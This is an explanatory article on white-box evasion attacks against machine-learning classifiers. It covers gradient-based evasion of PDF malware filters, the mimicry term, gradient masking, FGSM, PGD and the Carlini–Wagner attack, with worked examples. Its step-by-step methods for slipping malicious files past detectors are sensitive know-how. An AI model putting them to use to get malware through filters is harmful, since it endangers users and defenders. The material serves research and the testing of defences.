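# White-box evasion attacks: how inputs are built to pass a machine-learning system when its model is known

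## What a white-box evasion attack is

An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained machine-learning model gives the answer an attacker wants. It takes place once the model is in use and does not alter the model or its training data. The attack is *white-box* when the attacker knows the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), its weights (the numbers set during training) and any defence around it. This knowledge lets the attacker calculate which changes will help instead of having to guess, as other attackers do.

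An attacker might email a PDF file that installs malicious software when opened. The mail server checks attachments with a filter, a classifier that decides whether an input is benign or malicious. The filter uses numerical features of the file, such as how often certain keywords of the PDF format occur in it. The attacker adds harmless material to the file, which changes these features while the malicious part stays in place and still runs. After enough additions, the filter lets the file through. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) studied this case in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (first published in 2013). They note that deleting content from such a file is not feasible and that adding content may change several features at once.

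Current definitions come from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy which the US standards institute NIST publishes as AI 100-2e2025. The taxonomy separates evasion from *poisoning*, in which the attacker interferes with training, for instance by adding doctored examples to the training data. Backdoor attacks need access to both training and inputs, because the attacker plants a pattern during training and later puts the same pattern into an input.

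### Scores, losses and gradients

Most filters compute a score, g(x), from a file's features, x, before they label the file. In the notation of Biggio and colleagues, a file with a negative score counts as benign and any other file as malicious, so the threshold is zero. An attacker who knows a malicious file's score can see how far it must fall for the file to pass as benign.

A network that sorts images into many classes produces one raw score, called a *logit*, for each class. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The *loss* measures how wrong the model is on one example with a known answer. A common choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right class. In this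 example, the loss is about 0.4 if the first class is right and about 2.4 if the last one is.

Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights. The training program holds the examples fixed and calculates how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. These rates make up the *weight gradient*. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and uses the same rules of calculus to find the *input gradient*, which is how fast the score or the loss changes as each feature of the input changes.

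An invented filter with two features makes the difference visible. Let x₁ count the scripts in a file and x₂ the fonts, and let the score be

g(x) = 2x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 1.

A malicious file with two scripts and four fonts scores 1, and the filter blocks it. The gradient with respect to the weights is (2, 4), which are the file's feature values. The input gradient is (2, −0.5), so each further script raises the score by 2 and each further font lowers it by 0.5. The attacker needs the scripts, so they add fonts instead. Two more fonts bring the score to zero, which still counts as malicious, and a third brings it to −0.5, so the file passes. For a linear filter, the input gradient is the same everywhere. For a neural network, it differs from one input to the next, so the attacker has to recalculate it as the input changes.

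### The attack as an optimisation problem

Stated in general, the attacker starts from a malicious input x₀ and looks for the x that solves

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ ε.

Here d is a measure of distance and ε is the *perturbation budget*, the largest change the attacker may make. The problem can include other constraints, for example that a feature may only increase. Any score below zero is enough to evade the system, but Biggio and colleagues explain that the attacker pushes the score as low as possible because a defender can catch inputs that only just cross the threshold by moving it slightly. With many classes, the attacker usually maximises the loss on the correct label under the same kind of budget.

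Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, instead look for the smallest change r that makes the network assign x + r to a chosen wrong class, while every pixel stays within its allowed range. The smallest change shows how sensitive a model is, whereas the budgeted version shows how much damage an attacker can do with changes up to a given size. An attacker has every reason to use the whole budget, and Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed.

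From here on, an *adversarial example* means an input changed within a stated limit so that the model gets it wrong. NIST's glossary defines the term more broadly, as any modified input that makes the model misbehave.

An attack is *targeted* when the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance, such as having a stop sign classified as a speed-limit sign, and *untargeted* when any wrong answer will do. Carlini and Wagner (2016) observe in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that an untargeted attack amounts to running a targeted attack for every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input. The two kinds of attack are the same for a filter with two labels, since there is only one wrong answer.

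### Measuring the change

The budget is meaningful only once a distance measure is chosen. Most work uses the Lp family, which raises the absolute change in each feature to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. The extreme cases, L0 and L∞, have their own simple definitions.

Suppose an image has three pixels with brightness (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) on a scale from 0 to 1. Change A turns it into (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), leaving the first pixel unchanged. Change B turns it into (0.5, 0.8, 0.6), moving every pixel up or down by 0.3.

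| Distance | What it measures | Change A: (0, +0.3, −0.4) | Change B: (+0.3, +0.3, −0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many pixels changed | 2 | 3 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| L2 | straight-line distance | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| L∞ | largest change to any one pixel | 0.4 | 0.3 |

An L∞ budget of 0.3 permits B and forbids A, while an L2 budget of 0.5 permits A and forbids B. So a claim that a model withstands changes "up to 0.3" means very little without the distance used. The choice of distance also affects how the attack looks. Biggio and Roli write that in images, L2 and L∞ budgets produce a faint blur over all the pixels, while an L1 budget produces a few strong specks. None of these distances matches human perception exactly, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best.

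### Three meanings of "undetected"

A successful attack is often called "undetected", which can mean that the filter classified the input as benign, that a separate *attack detector* raised no alarm, or that a person looking at the input noticed nothing. An input can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

The sense based on human perception comes from image research. Szegedy and colleagues changed pictures so slightly that people could hardly see a difference, but the network misclassified them. In their tests on handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable left 51% correctly classified, while far fainter adversarial changes reduced accuracy to zero.

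This sense mostly doesn't apply to malware filters. As Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, whether a file is malicious depends on whether it does harm when it runs, not on a person's judgement. An attacker can therefore change a thousand bytes as long as the file keeps its harmful behaviour. *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification* (2024) drops the limit on the size of changes for a similar reason. The classifiers it studies look for web addresses that malware generates automatically, and they process network requests that ordinary users never see.

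An attack detector rejects any input in which it finds signs of manipulation, whatever the classifier's output. The attacker then has to get a single input past both models, and a change that fools the classifier may itself trigger the detector.

### What the attacker knows

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) distinguish attackers by what they know about a detector meant to catch adversarial inputs. A *perfect-knowledge* attacker has the detector's parameters and can build inputs to fool both the classifier and the detector. A *limited-knowledge* attacker knows the type of defence and how it was trained, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. A *zero-knowledge* attacker does not know the detector exists and targets only the classifier.

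The more familiar terms are white-box, grey-box and black-box, but authors define them differently. NIST, for instance, counts the training data as part of white-box knowledge, although computing an input gradient takes only the architecture and the weights. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) criticizes the defence papers it examines for this inconsistency. In a black-box attack, the attacker may only be able to submit inputs and read the answers, or may attack a *surrogate* model in place of the real one.

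Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that many papers claim white-box security only against an attacker who doesn't know the defence exists. This threat model is weaker than most black-box settings, where the attacker at least knows what is being defended and how. Carlini and Wagner had introduced the unaware attacker to show that some defences fail even then. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, they regret not having made that purpose explicit.

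### Why defenders assume full knowledge

Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography, says that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Cryptographers do keep keys secret, and Carlini and colleagues ask that any secret in a machine-learning defence behave like a key, which means that the defender can easily replace it after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system. A model's weights fit this description badly. Replacing them means training again, and a model that runs on phones or inside antivirus software is stored on hardware the attacker can buy. Weights on a company's servers can also leak.

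Attackers don't always need a leak to know the model. Gmail used a small neural network called Magika to identify an attachment's type and send it to the right specialised malware scanner. Google had published Magika, and Nasr and colleagues, most of them at Google, established that the production system ran the published weights. By changing 13 bytes, they could make Magika misidentify a malicious file's type in 90% of cases. The file then went to a scanner built for another type, so the attack didn't have to evade the right scanner, which would have been much harder. Google has since deployed a hardened version, and a well-resourced attacker now needs to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

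Assuming the attacker knows the model is also useful regardless of how real attackers behave, because a defence that holds against someone who knows everything also holds against someone who knows less, while the reverse is not always true. The same reasoning applies when there is no attacker and the concern is rare accidents. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, while a deliberate search for the worst input is far more likely to find it.

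One objection is that hardly anyone attacks this way. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then examined phishing pages that had left a security company's detector uncertain. Most were unlike anything in its training data. According to Vassilev and colleagues, a closer look at 100 evasive pages found tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images. On this view, attackers use whatever method takes the least effort, and that seldom involves gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about network intrusion detection, where outsiders have neither the model's gradients nor any intended way of querying it.

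This is good evidence about common attacks and weaker evidence about rare ones. The phishing sample included only pages with uncertain detector scores, so it would miss pages from an attack like Biggio's, which lowers the score so far that the detector passes them with high confidence. An incident database includes only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues write that they "cannot prove it (yet)". Their argument seems strongest as advice on spending. A defence that stops only poorly informed attackers can be worth buying because most attackers are poorly informed, but the argument doesn't show that such a defence is secure against well-informed ones.

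### From spam filters to neural networks

In the earliest work, Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Lowd and Meek soon afterwards, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get spam past a linear filter and leave it readable. Biggio and Roli describe the method as disguising words typical of spam or adding words typical of legitimate mail, starting with those that carried the largest weights. For a linear filter, this already amounts to following the input gradient.

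In 2013 two groups independently developed gradient-based attacks on more complicated models. Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand what image networks had learned, rather than studying security, and searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's output. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group expected visible changes to the background or the object itself. Instead, the resulting pictures looked untouched, but the network labelled them "ostrich". The group called them adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers have the same problem, though many readers thought it was peculiar to deep networks.

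The other group came from security, where some researchers had begun to hope that nonlinear filters would be harder to evade. Šrndić and Laskov had built such a filter for malicious PDFs, and their most aggressive attack on it succeeded for only 0.025% of the files. They attributed this to the filter's nonlinearity. Biggio and his co-authors, who soon included Šrndić and Laskov, suspected that the attack had failed because it suited linear filters, and nobody had yet designed one for nonlinear filters. They based their own attack on the gradient of the filter's score, which shows which features matter at any given point, even when the function is nonlinear.

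## Following the gradient of a filter's score: the 2013 attack on PDF malware filters

A linear filter scores an input x as g(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The gradient of this score with respect to x is w, so an attacker who knows the weights knows which way to move every feature.

This knowledge is most useful when there are many features. Take a filter with 784 features, the number of pixels in a 28 × 28 image, and suppose every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1. The attacker may change each feature by at most 0.03. If they lower every feature with a positive weight by 0.03 and raise every feature with a negative weight by the same amount, each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003. All the changes together lower it by 784 × 0.003, or about 2.35.

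If an attacker makes changes of the same size but picks each direction at random, about half of the changes raise the score and the other half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of features, and here it is √784 × 0.003, or about 0.08. Knowing the right direction for each change makes the shift 28 times as large.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* puts this in general form. If each of n features may change by ε and the weights have an average size of m, the attacker can shift the score by ε·m·n. The L∞ size of the change stays ε however many features there are. With 3,136 features and weights of the same size, the well-chosen shift would quadruple to about 9.4, while the random one would only double to 0.17.

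The same paper reports a test on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The attack changed every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, using the sign of the pixel's weight to decide whether to raise or lower its value. This raised the error rate to 99%. A person would not recognise the pattern of changes as having anything to do with 3s and 7s.

### Descending a curved score

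An attacker doesn't have to invert a filter's transformation of the features, because the gradient at the current input is enough to choose the next small change. In a passage that Biggio and Roli quote, Šrndić and Laskov suspected that their nonlinear PDF filter had resisted attack because its transformation was "mathematically hard to invert".

Biggio and colleagues turned this into a short procedure, a form of *gradient descent*. They write the perturbation budget as d_max.

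1. Start from the malicious input x₀.
2. Calculate the gradient of the score at the current input and rescale it to length 1, so that it gives only a direction.
3. Move a fixed distance t in the opposite direction, which lowers the score as steeply as possible.
4. If the new input is farther than d_max from x₀, project it back onto the edge of the permitted region.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a step lowers the score by less than a small tolerance.

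(The published pseudocode has the subtraction in the stopping rule the wrong way round. Read literally, it would end the attack after the first successful step.)

Suppose the budget is an L2 distance of 2.5 from x₀, and the attacker has changed two features by 3 and 4, which puts the input at a distance of 5. Projection halves both changes, to 1.5 and 2, which brings the input back to a distance of 2.5. This step also enforces other limits, such as the allowed range of a pixel.

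Some features, such as keyword counts, can only change by whole numbers. The attacker could try every single change and keep the best, but this means evaluating the score many times per step. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes a rule that needs fewer evaluations, in which the attacker changes the feature with the largest gradient component among those they can change. Because a whole unit can be a large step on a curved score, the attacker also skips any change that would raise the objective.

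The procedure finds a *local* minimum, a point where no small step lowers the score. Other changes within the budget may lead to a much lower score, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the input couldn't have been altered to pass the filter.

### Two gradients worked out

The procedure requires only that the attacker can calculate the filter's gradient. Biggio and colleagues derive this gradient for the two kinds of nonlinear filter they attack.

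A *support vector machine* (SVM) compares a new input with certain training examples, its support vectors. Its score is

g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b.

Here yᵢ is +1 for a malicious support vector xᵢ and −1 for a benign one, αᵢ is the positive weight that training gave it, and K is the *kernel*, a measure of similarity. If K is the ordinary dot product, the machine is linear. A popular nonlinear choice, the RBF kernel, is exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), which equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The number γ sets how fast it falls. The gradient is then

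∇g(x) = −2γ Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(x − xᵢ).

Moving against this gradient takes the input away from malicious support vectors and towards benign ones. The factor K shrinks with distance, so distant support vectors have almost no influence on the direction.

The other filter is a neural network with one hidden layer, an intermediate set of units between the features and the output. Each hidden unit computes uₖ = σ(Σⱼ vₖⱼxⱼ + bₖ), where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The network's output is g(x) = σ(Σₖ wₖuₖ + b). The chain rule of calculus gives the effect of feature i:

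∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) Σₖ wₖ uₖ(1 − uₖ) vₖᵢ.

Here vₖᵢ is the feature's weight in hidden unit k, uₖ(1 − uₖ) is how sensitive the unit is to its input at its current value, and wₖ is the unit's weight in the output. The factor g(1 − g) is how sensitive the output is to its input. It is at most 0.25, and it strongly affects the results on neural networks.

### Regions without data and the mimicry term

Training shapes a filter's score near the training examples. Elsewhere the score can take almost any value without making the filter less accurate on ordinary data. If the filter's boundary encloses the malicious examples and everything outside it counts as benign, descent works well, because moving the input away from known malware is enough. If the boundary instead encloses the benign examples, the same movement can take the input into a region where it resembles neither malware nor legitimate files,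 and where the score is flat and still counts as malicious.

An attacker who works from a surrogate may also find that an input that appears to evade it fails against the real filter, because the surrogate's score is a poor guide to the target's in regions without data.

Biggio and colleagues respond by changing what the attacker minimises. In place of g(x) alone, they use

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h),

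where the sum runs over n benign examples that the attacker has collected. The sum is a *kernel density estimate*, a rough measure of how common legitimate inputs are near x. Each benign example contributes 1 if x coincides with it and less as x moves away, at a rate that the bandwidth h controls. With the bandwidth of 10 that they chose for PDF files, a benign file that differs by 10 keywords contributes 0.37, and one that differs by 50 contributes less than 0.01. Minimising F therefore pulls the input towards places where known benign examples cluster.

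They call this the *mimicry* term, after attacks on network intrusion detectors in which malicious packets imitate normal traffic. The number λ sets its strength, and with λ = 0 the attack is plain descent. The term has an effect only if λ/(nh) is at least comparable with the range of the filter's scores. In the PDF experiment they used λ = 500 and no more than the 50 nearest benign files, so λ/(nh) was about 1.

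The term makes the attacker's route less direct, so reaching the same score usually takes more changes. As the 2014 chapter points out, it can also steer the attacker past inputs in empty regions that would have evaded the filter. This is most damaging to the attack when few changes are allowed.

A demonstration on handwritten digits shows the difference between plain descent and mimicry. The target was a linear SVM trained on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s. The attacker started from a 3 and changed the total brightness by 10 grey levels per step, up to 5,000 in all. A single pixel ranges from 0 to 255. With plain descent, the score fell quickly and the SVM soon labelled the image a 7, although it looked only slightly like one. With mimicry, the score fell more slowly and the final image looked like a blend of a 3 and a 7. Mimicry was unnecessary here because plain descent already worked.

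### The experiment on PDF files

A PDF file consists of objects such as pages, scripts and comments, with keywords that identify each object's type. The filters that Biggio and colleagues attacked used only the keyword counts. The attacker could not lower these counts but could raise them by appending a new version of the file with extra objects, which the format allows. Distance from the original file was measured in L1, which here is the number of added keywords, and the budget ranged from 0 to 50.

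The researchers took 500 malicious files from Contagio, a public malware collection, and 500 benign files from the web. They split these at random into halves for training and testing, repeated the split five times and averaged the results. Each training half contained about 100 different keywords, and they capped the count of each keyword in a file at 100 so that a few unusual files would not dominate.

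For each filter, they fixed the false positive rate, the share of benign files it wrongly flags, at 0.5% and measured how many malicious files got through as the budget grew. Fixing the rate makes the comparison meaningful, because a filter can catch more malware simply by flagging more files of every kind. But a test half contained only about 250 benign files, so 0.5% corresponds to one or two files. The experiment can therefore establish large effects, but small differences between filters are less reliable.

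An attacker with full knowledge almost always got past the linear SVMs after adding 5 to 10 keywords, at every regularisation strength Biggio and colleagues tried. An L1 budget limits the total number of keywords added, so the attack on a linear filter kept adding the keyword that counted most strongly towards "benign" until its count reached the cap, then moved on to the next. The strongest keyword was usually /Linearized, which marks a file laid out for fast viewing on the web. It is common in legitimate files, but adding it doesn't make a malicious file any safer.

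SVMs with the RBF kernel were harder to evade, but they also missed more and more malicious files as the budget grew. This type of classifier had seemed very robust in Šrndić and Laskov's own tests.

Biggio and colleagues then tested an attacker who could not inspect the trained filter but knew which keywords it counted and what type of classifier it was. The attacker collected 100 files, a fifth as many as the filter had been trained on, ran them through the filter to get labels, and trained a surrogate classifier on those labels. Attacks computed on the surrogate got past the real filter only slightly less often than attacks made with full knowledge of it. Using the files' true labels instead made little difference, because the filter had labelled almost all of them correctly.

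The surrogate had favourable conditions because its 100 files came from the same collection as the target's training data. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF filters, reports that surrogate attacks evaded most of the classifiers only after adding 30 to 40 keywords. That is still a modest change to a file, but it is several times as many keywords as an attacker with full knowledge needed to evade a linear SVM.

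The survey also says the experiment's main gap is that Biggio and colleagues changed lists of keyword counts but never built the corresponding PDF files. They considered that step straightforward for this filter, but inserted objects can change how a file behaves or break the exploit inside it. The figures therefore measure how easily the classifiers can be evaded, not how many working malicious files an attacker could have produced.

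Filters that count features an attacker can freely add are still vulnerable. In *Learning to Look Benign* (2026), adding 20 entries to each program's list of imported system functions reduced the share of malware that a Windows detector caught from 87.5% to 30%.

### Why neural networks looked robust

Neural networks withstood plain descent much better than either type of SVM, but the formula for their gradient suggests that this was because the gradient became very small, not because the networks were more secure. The factor g(1 − g) in the formula is 0.25 when the network's output g is 0.5 and only about 0.001 when it is 0.999. When the network is almost certain that a file is malicious, small changes to the file therefore hardly affect the score. Biggio and colleagues found that for most malicious files, descent stopped after a few steps without reaching an input that evaded the network.

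The factor g(1 − g) is the same for every feature, so it shortens the gradient without changing its direction, and the attack rescales the gradient to length 1 anyway. The stopping rule is therefore a likely cause of failure. On a plateau, no single step lowers the score by more than the tolerance, so the attack ends even if its direction was useful.

The mimicry term has its own gradient, which doesn't vanish where the network's score is flat. When Biggio and colleagues added it, far more malicious files got past the networks, both when the attacker knew the network fully and when the attacker worked from a surrogate. The networks had looked strong before because the attack followed only the score's gradient and stalled where the score was flat.

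Mimicry made attacks on linear SVMs less successful, because following the gradient directly was already the best route and the detour used up the allowed changes. It clearly helped against an SVM with an RBF kernel (γ = 1) when the attacker had full knowledge, but Biggio and colleagues saw no significant improvement when the attacker used a surrogate model instead.

A small invented example shows the difference between a flat score and a secure filter. A support vector machine with an RBF kernel has a single feature, a malicious support vector at 0 and a benign one at 4, both with weight 1, and bias b = 0. By symmetry, the score crosses zero at 2 for any γ. The table gives the score and its slope for an attacker whose sample has reached 1.5.

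| Kernel | Score at 1.5 | Slope at 1.5 | Score reaches zero at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide (γ = 0.1) | 0.26 | −0.51 | 2 |
| Narrow (γ = 5) | 0.000013 | −0.0002 | 2 |

The attacker needs to move the same distance in both cases, but with the narrow kernel the slope is so close to zero that an attack whose steps are proportional to it would barely move.

Han and Rubinstein measured this effect on real data in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (2017). They trained RBF machines to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, then ran plain descent for up to 30 steps to change the answer. Every attempt to turn a 1 into a 2 succeeded at γ = 0.01, but only 1.5% did at γ = 0.5, while accuracy on unmodified digits fell by less than one percentage point. Most of the drop in the success rate came between γ = 0.1, where it was 90%, and γ = 0.125, where it was 36%. They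 attribute the drop to the gap between support vectors of opposite classes. When the gap is wide compared with the reach of the kernel, descent gets stuck in the middle or even turns back.

Han and Rubinstein conclude that a suitable γ can make these machines more robust to gradient descent. This is true of the attack they ran, but their results with all ten digits make a broader claim hard to support. A machine that handles all ten computes one score per digit and picks the highest. At γ = 0.5, plain descent on the top score succeeded only about 24% of the time, partly because it can also lower the runner-up's score and leave the order unchanged. When they followed the gradient of the *ratio* between the top two scores instead, the success rate rose to 100% on the same type of machine, with changes of about the same size.

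The ratio was less effective on another collection of digits, where it raised success from 38% to 71%. The second-highest score there was always negative, so lowering the ratio didn't reliably bring the two scores closer. The method is also useless for a filter with two labels, because one score is the negative of the other and the ratio is always −1. The low success rates against the two-label machines therefore show only that plain descent fails within 30 steps, and a better attack might still succeed. Later researchers called this kind of false robustness *gradient masking*.

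### Enclosing the benign class

Biggio and colleagues also suggest training filters with a penalty for labelling regions with little data as benign. If a filter treats such regions as benign, an attacker only has to make a file unlike known malware. A filter that draws a tight boundary around legitimate files and rejects everything else forces the attacker to imitate a legitimate file closely, which may be impossible because a malicious PDF still has to contain a working exploit.

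A tighter boundary causes more false alarms, because legitimate files vary and new ones will sometimes fall outside a boundary that closely fits the old ones. Biggio and colleagues expected this increase, but they did not measure it or test the defence in the 2013 paper.

Enclosure also requires the attacker to make malicious files resemble benign ones, which is roughly what the mimicry term already does. Its value therefore depends on how closely the attacker can imitate benign files. In the PDF experiment, the attacker could only increase keyword counts. This helped the defender, because a malicious file with too many of some keyword could not be made to match a benign one.

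Biggio and Roli describe a later test on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, which had to recognise 28 kinds of object. A deep network turned each image into a list of features, and an SVM classified the features. The defended version rejected any image whose features were far from those of the training images. This helped against small changes but caused some extra errors on unaltered images. It stopped working against larger changes because the features of the altered images became indistinguishable from those of the attacker's target class, even though the images still looked nothing like that class. A tighter boundary can't separate inputs whose features coincide, so Biggio and Roli argue that such cases call for retraining or redesigning the deeper layers of the network that produce the features.

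## Stronger attacks on neural networks: repeated steps and smallest changes

How an attacker should use the input gradient depends on how the budget measures the change. In the PDF experiment, all the added keywords shared one L1 budget, so it made sense to start with the most influential. Attacks on images usually have an L∞ budget, which limits each pixel separately. Changing one pixel doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so the attacker does best to change them all.

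### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Let J(x) be the network's loss on the correct label, and let gᵢ be the component of the input gradient for pixel i. For a small change δ,

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ.

An L∞ budget of ε lets each δᵢ take any value between −ε and +ε. As with a linear filter, each term is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, so the best change is

δ = ε · sign(∇J(x)).

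Under an L2 budget, the same reasoning gives a change proportional to the gradient itself.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced this attack as the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM). It needs only one gradient calculation per image. For logistic regression, which passes a linear score through a sigmoid, it finds the most damaging change the budget allows. For a neural network it only approximates that change, though often well enough. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the attack made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. With ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, another network misclassified 87% of the images.

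The approximation fails when the loss curves within the distance of the step. Take an invented loss on two pixels,

J = x₁ − 30(x₂ − 0.47)²,

which rises steadily with the first pixel and peaks when the second is at 0.47. Both pixels start at 0.50, where the loss is 0.473 and the gradient is (1, −1.8). With a budget of 0.10, FGSM moves to (0.60, 0.40). The linear approximation predicts a loss of 0.753 there. The actual loss is 0.453, which is lower than at the start, because the second pixel has gone far past its peak.

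### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take many smaller steps, as the attack on PDF filters did. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) does this with the signs of the gradient, repeating the update

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ))),

where α is the step size and Π projects the result back into the permitted region. For an L∞ budget, projection means clipping, so any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value returns to the edge of its range. (The attack climbs the loss, but the name stuck because that is the same as descending the negative loss.) FGSM is the special case of a single step with α = ε.

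In the two-pixel example, a budget of 0.10 allows each pixel to range from 0.40 to 0.60. With a step size of 0.04, the attack takes the following path.

| Step | Gradient signs | Before clipping | After clipping | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.473 |
| 1 | (+, −) | (0.54, 0.46) | (0.54, 0.46) | 0.537 |
| 2 | (+, +) | (0.58, 0.50) | (0.58, 0.50) | 0.553 |
| 3 | (+, −) | (0.62, 0.46) | (0.60, 0.46) | 0.597 |
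| 4 | (+, +) | (0.64, 0.50) | (0.60, 0.50) | 0.573 |
| 5 | (+, −) | (0.64, 0.46) | (0.60, 0.46) | 0.597 |

Clipping first takes effect at step 3, when the first pixel would have reached 0.62. From then on, the first pixel stays at its limit while the second jumps back and forth across its peak. Step 5 returns to the same point as step 3, so the attack will alternate between the points from steps 3 and 4 forever. It still does much better than FGSM and comes close to the best possible loss of 0.600.

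Real attacks can also get stuck in cycles. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps per image against 12 defended models. Successful attacks typically needed about three steps, while failed ones had often entered a cycle on the edge of the permitted region. Because the same point always gives the same gradient, an attack that revisits a point will only repeat itself, so it can stop there without changing the result. Stopping early saved between 42% and 96% of the steps on ten models and less than 2% on the other two.

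PGD usually begins at a random point within the budget instead of at the original image, where the gradient may be tiny or misleading. An attacker can also run it from several random points and keep any run that succeeds. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random points for each of several images to test how much the starting point matters. The runs ended at points that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find points with much higher loss than PGD does.

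The experiment shows that more restarts rarely raise the loss by much. The method also assumes that a higher loss is what the attacker needs, and this assumption turned out to be the weaker part of the method.

### The smallest change: the Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner return to the problem that Szegedy and colleagues had posed, of finding the nearest input that the network assigns to a chosen class t. The condition "the network answers t" is hard to handle with gradients because the answer changes abruptly, so they replace it with a penalty and solve

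minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),

where

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ ).

Zᵢ is the logit of class i. If the target's logit is 3 and the highest of the others is 7, the penalty is 4. It falls to zero when the two logits are equal. With κ = 0, the penalty stops there, so the attack gains nothing by going further. With κ = 5, it keeps falling until the target leads by 5 logits. The network then misclassifies the input with more confidence, but the attack has to change the input more. Inputs misclassified with more confidence are also more likely to fool other models.

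The constant c sets the weight given to misclassification relative to keeping the change small. If c is too low, the attack leaves the image almost unchanged, and if it is too high, the attack moves quickly to the target class with little limit on distance. On handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but with larger changes than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works, trying a lower value after each success and a higher one after each failure. In their comparison of different penalties, they used 20 rounds of search with 10,000 gradient steps in each, or 200,000 steps for one image and one target class. Most runs came close to their final result within the first 1,000 steps.

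To keep the result a valid image, the attack sets each pixel to ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any number w, and adjusts w without any clipping. It then rounds each pixel to one of the 256 brightness levels that an image file can store. Rounding can undo very small changes, in which case a search through single-pixel changes restores the attack. Against one network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, changing the lowest-order bit of each pixel was enough for the attack to succeed.

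### Why the attack uses logits

Szegedy and colleagues had also minimised distance plus a penalty, but their penalty was the cross-entropy loss, which depends on probabilities. Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties and found that the best produced changes about a third the size of those from the worst, which was cross-entropy. Two of the penalties differed only in whether they calculated the margin from logits or probabilities. On handwritten digits, with randomly chosen targets and the tanh substitution, the logit version succeeded every time and the probability version succeeded 44% of the time.

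The cause is the same flattening that stalled plain descent on the PDF networks. When a network is almost certain, small changes to the input hardly change its probabilities. Carlini and Wagner found that along a straight line from an image to an adversarial example, the target class's logit rose almost linearly, while the gradient of a probability-based penalty grew from about one millionth to about a half.

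No single value of c works at both ends of that line. The attack needs a c of about a million to start moving, but a value that large makes the distance term irrelevant near the boundary. With logits, the penalty's gradient stays roughly constant, so one value of c can balance the two terms along the whole line.

Because the search is still local, the distance it reports is only an upper limit on the smallest change that would fool the network.

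### AutoAttack: removing the attacker's choices

By 2020 most papers tested their defences with PGD, and the results depended heavily on settings each research group chose for itself. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attributed many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. They built *AutoAttack*, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning.

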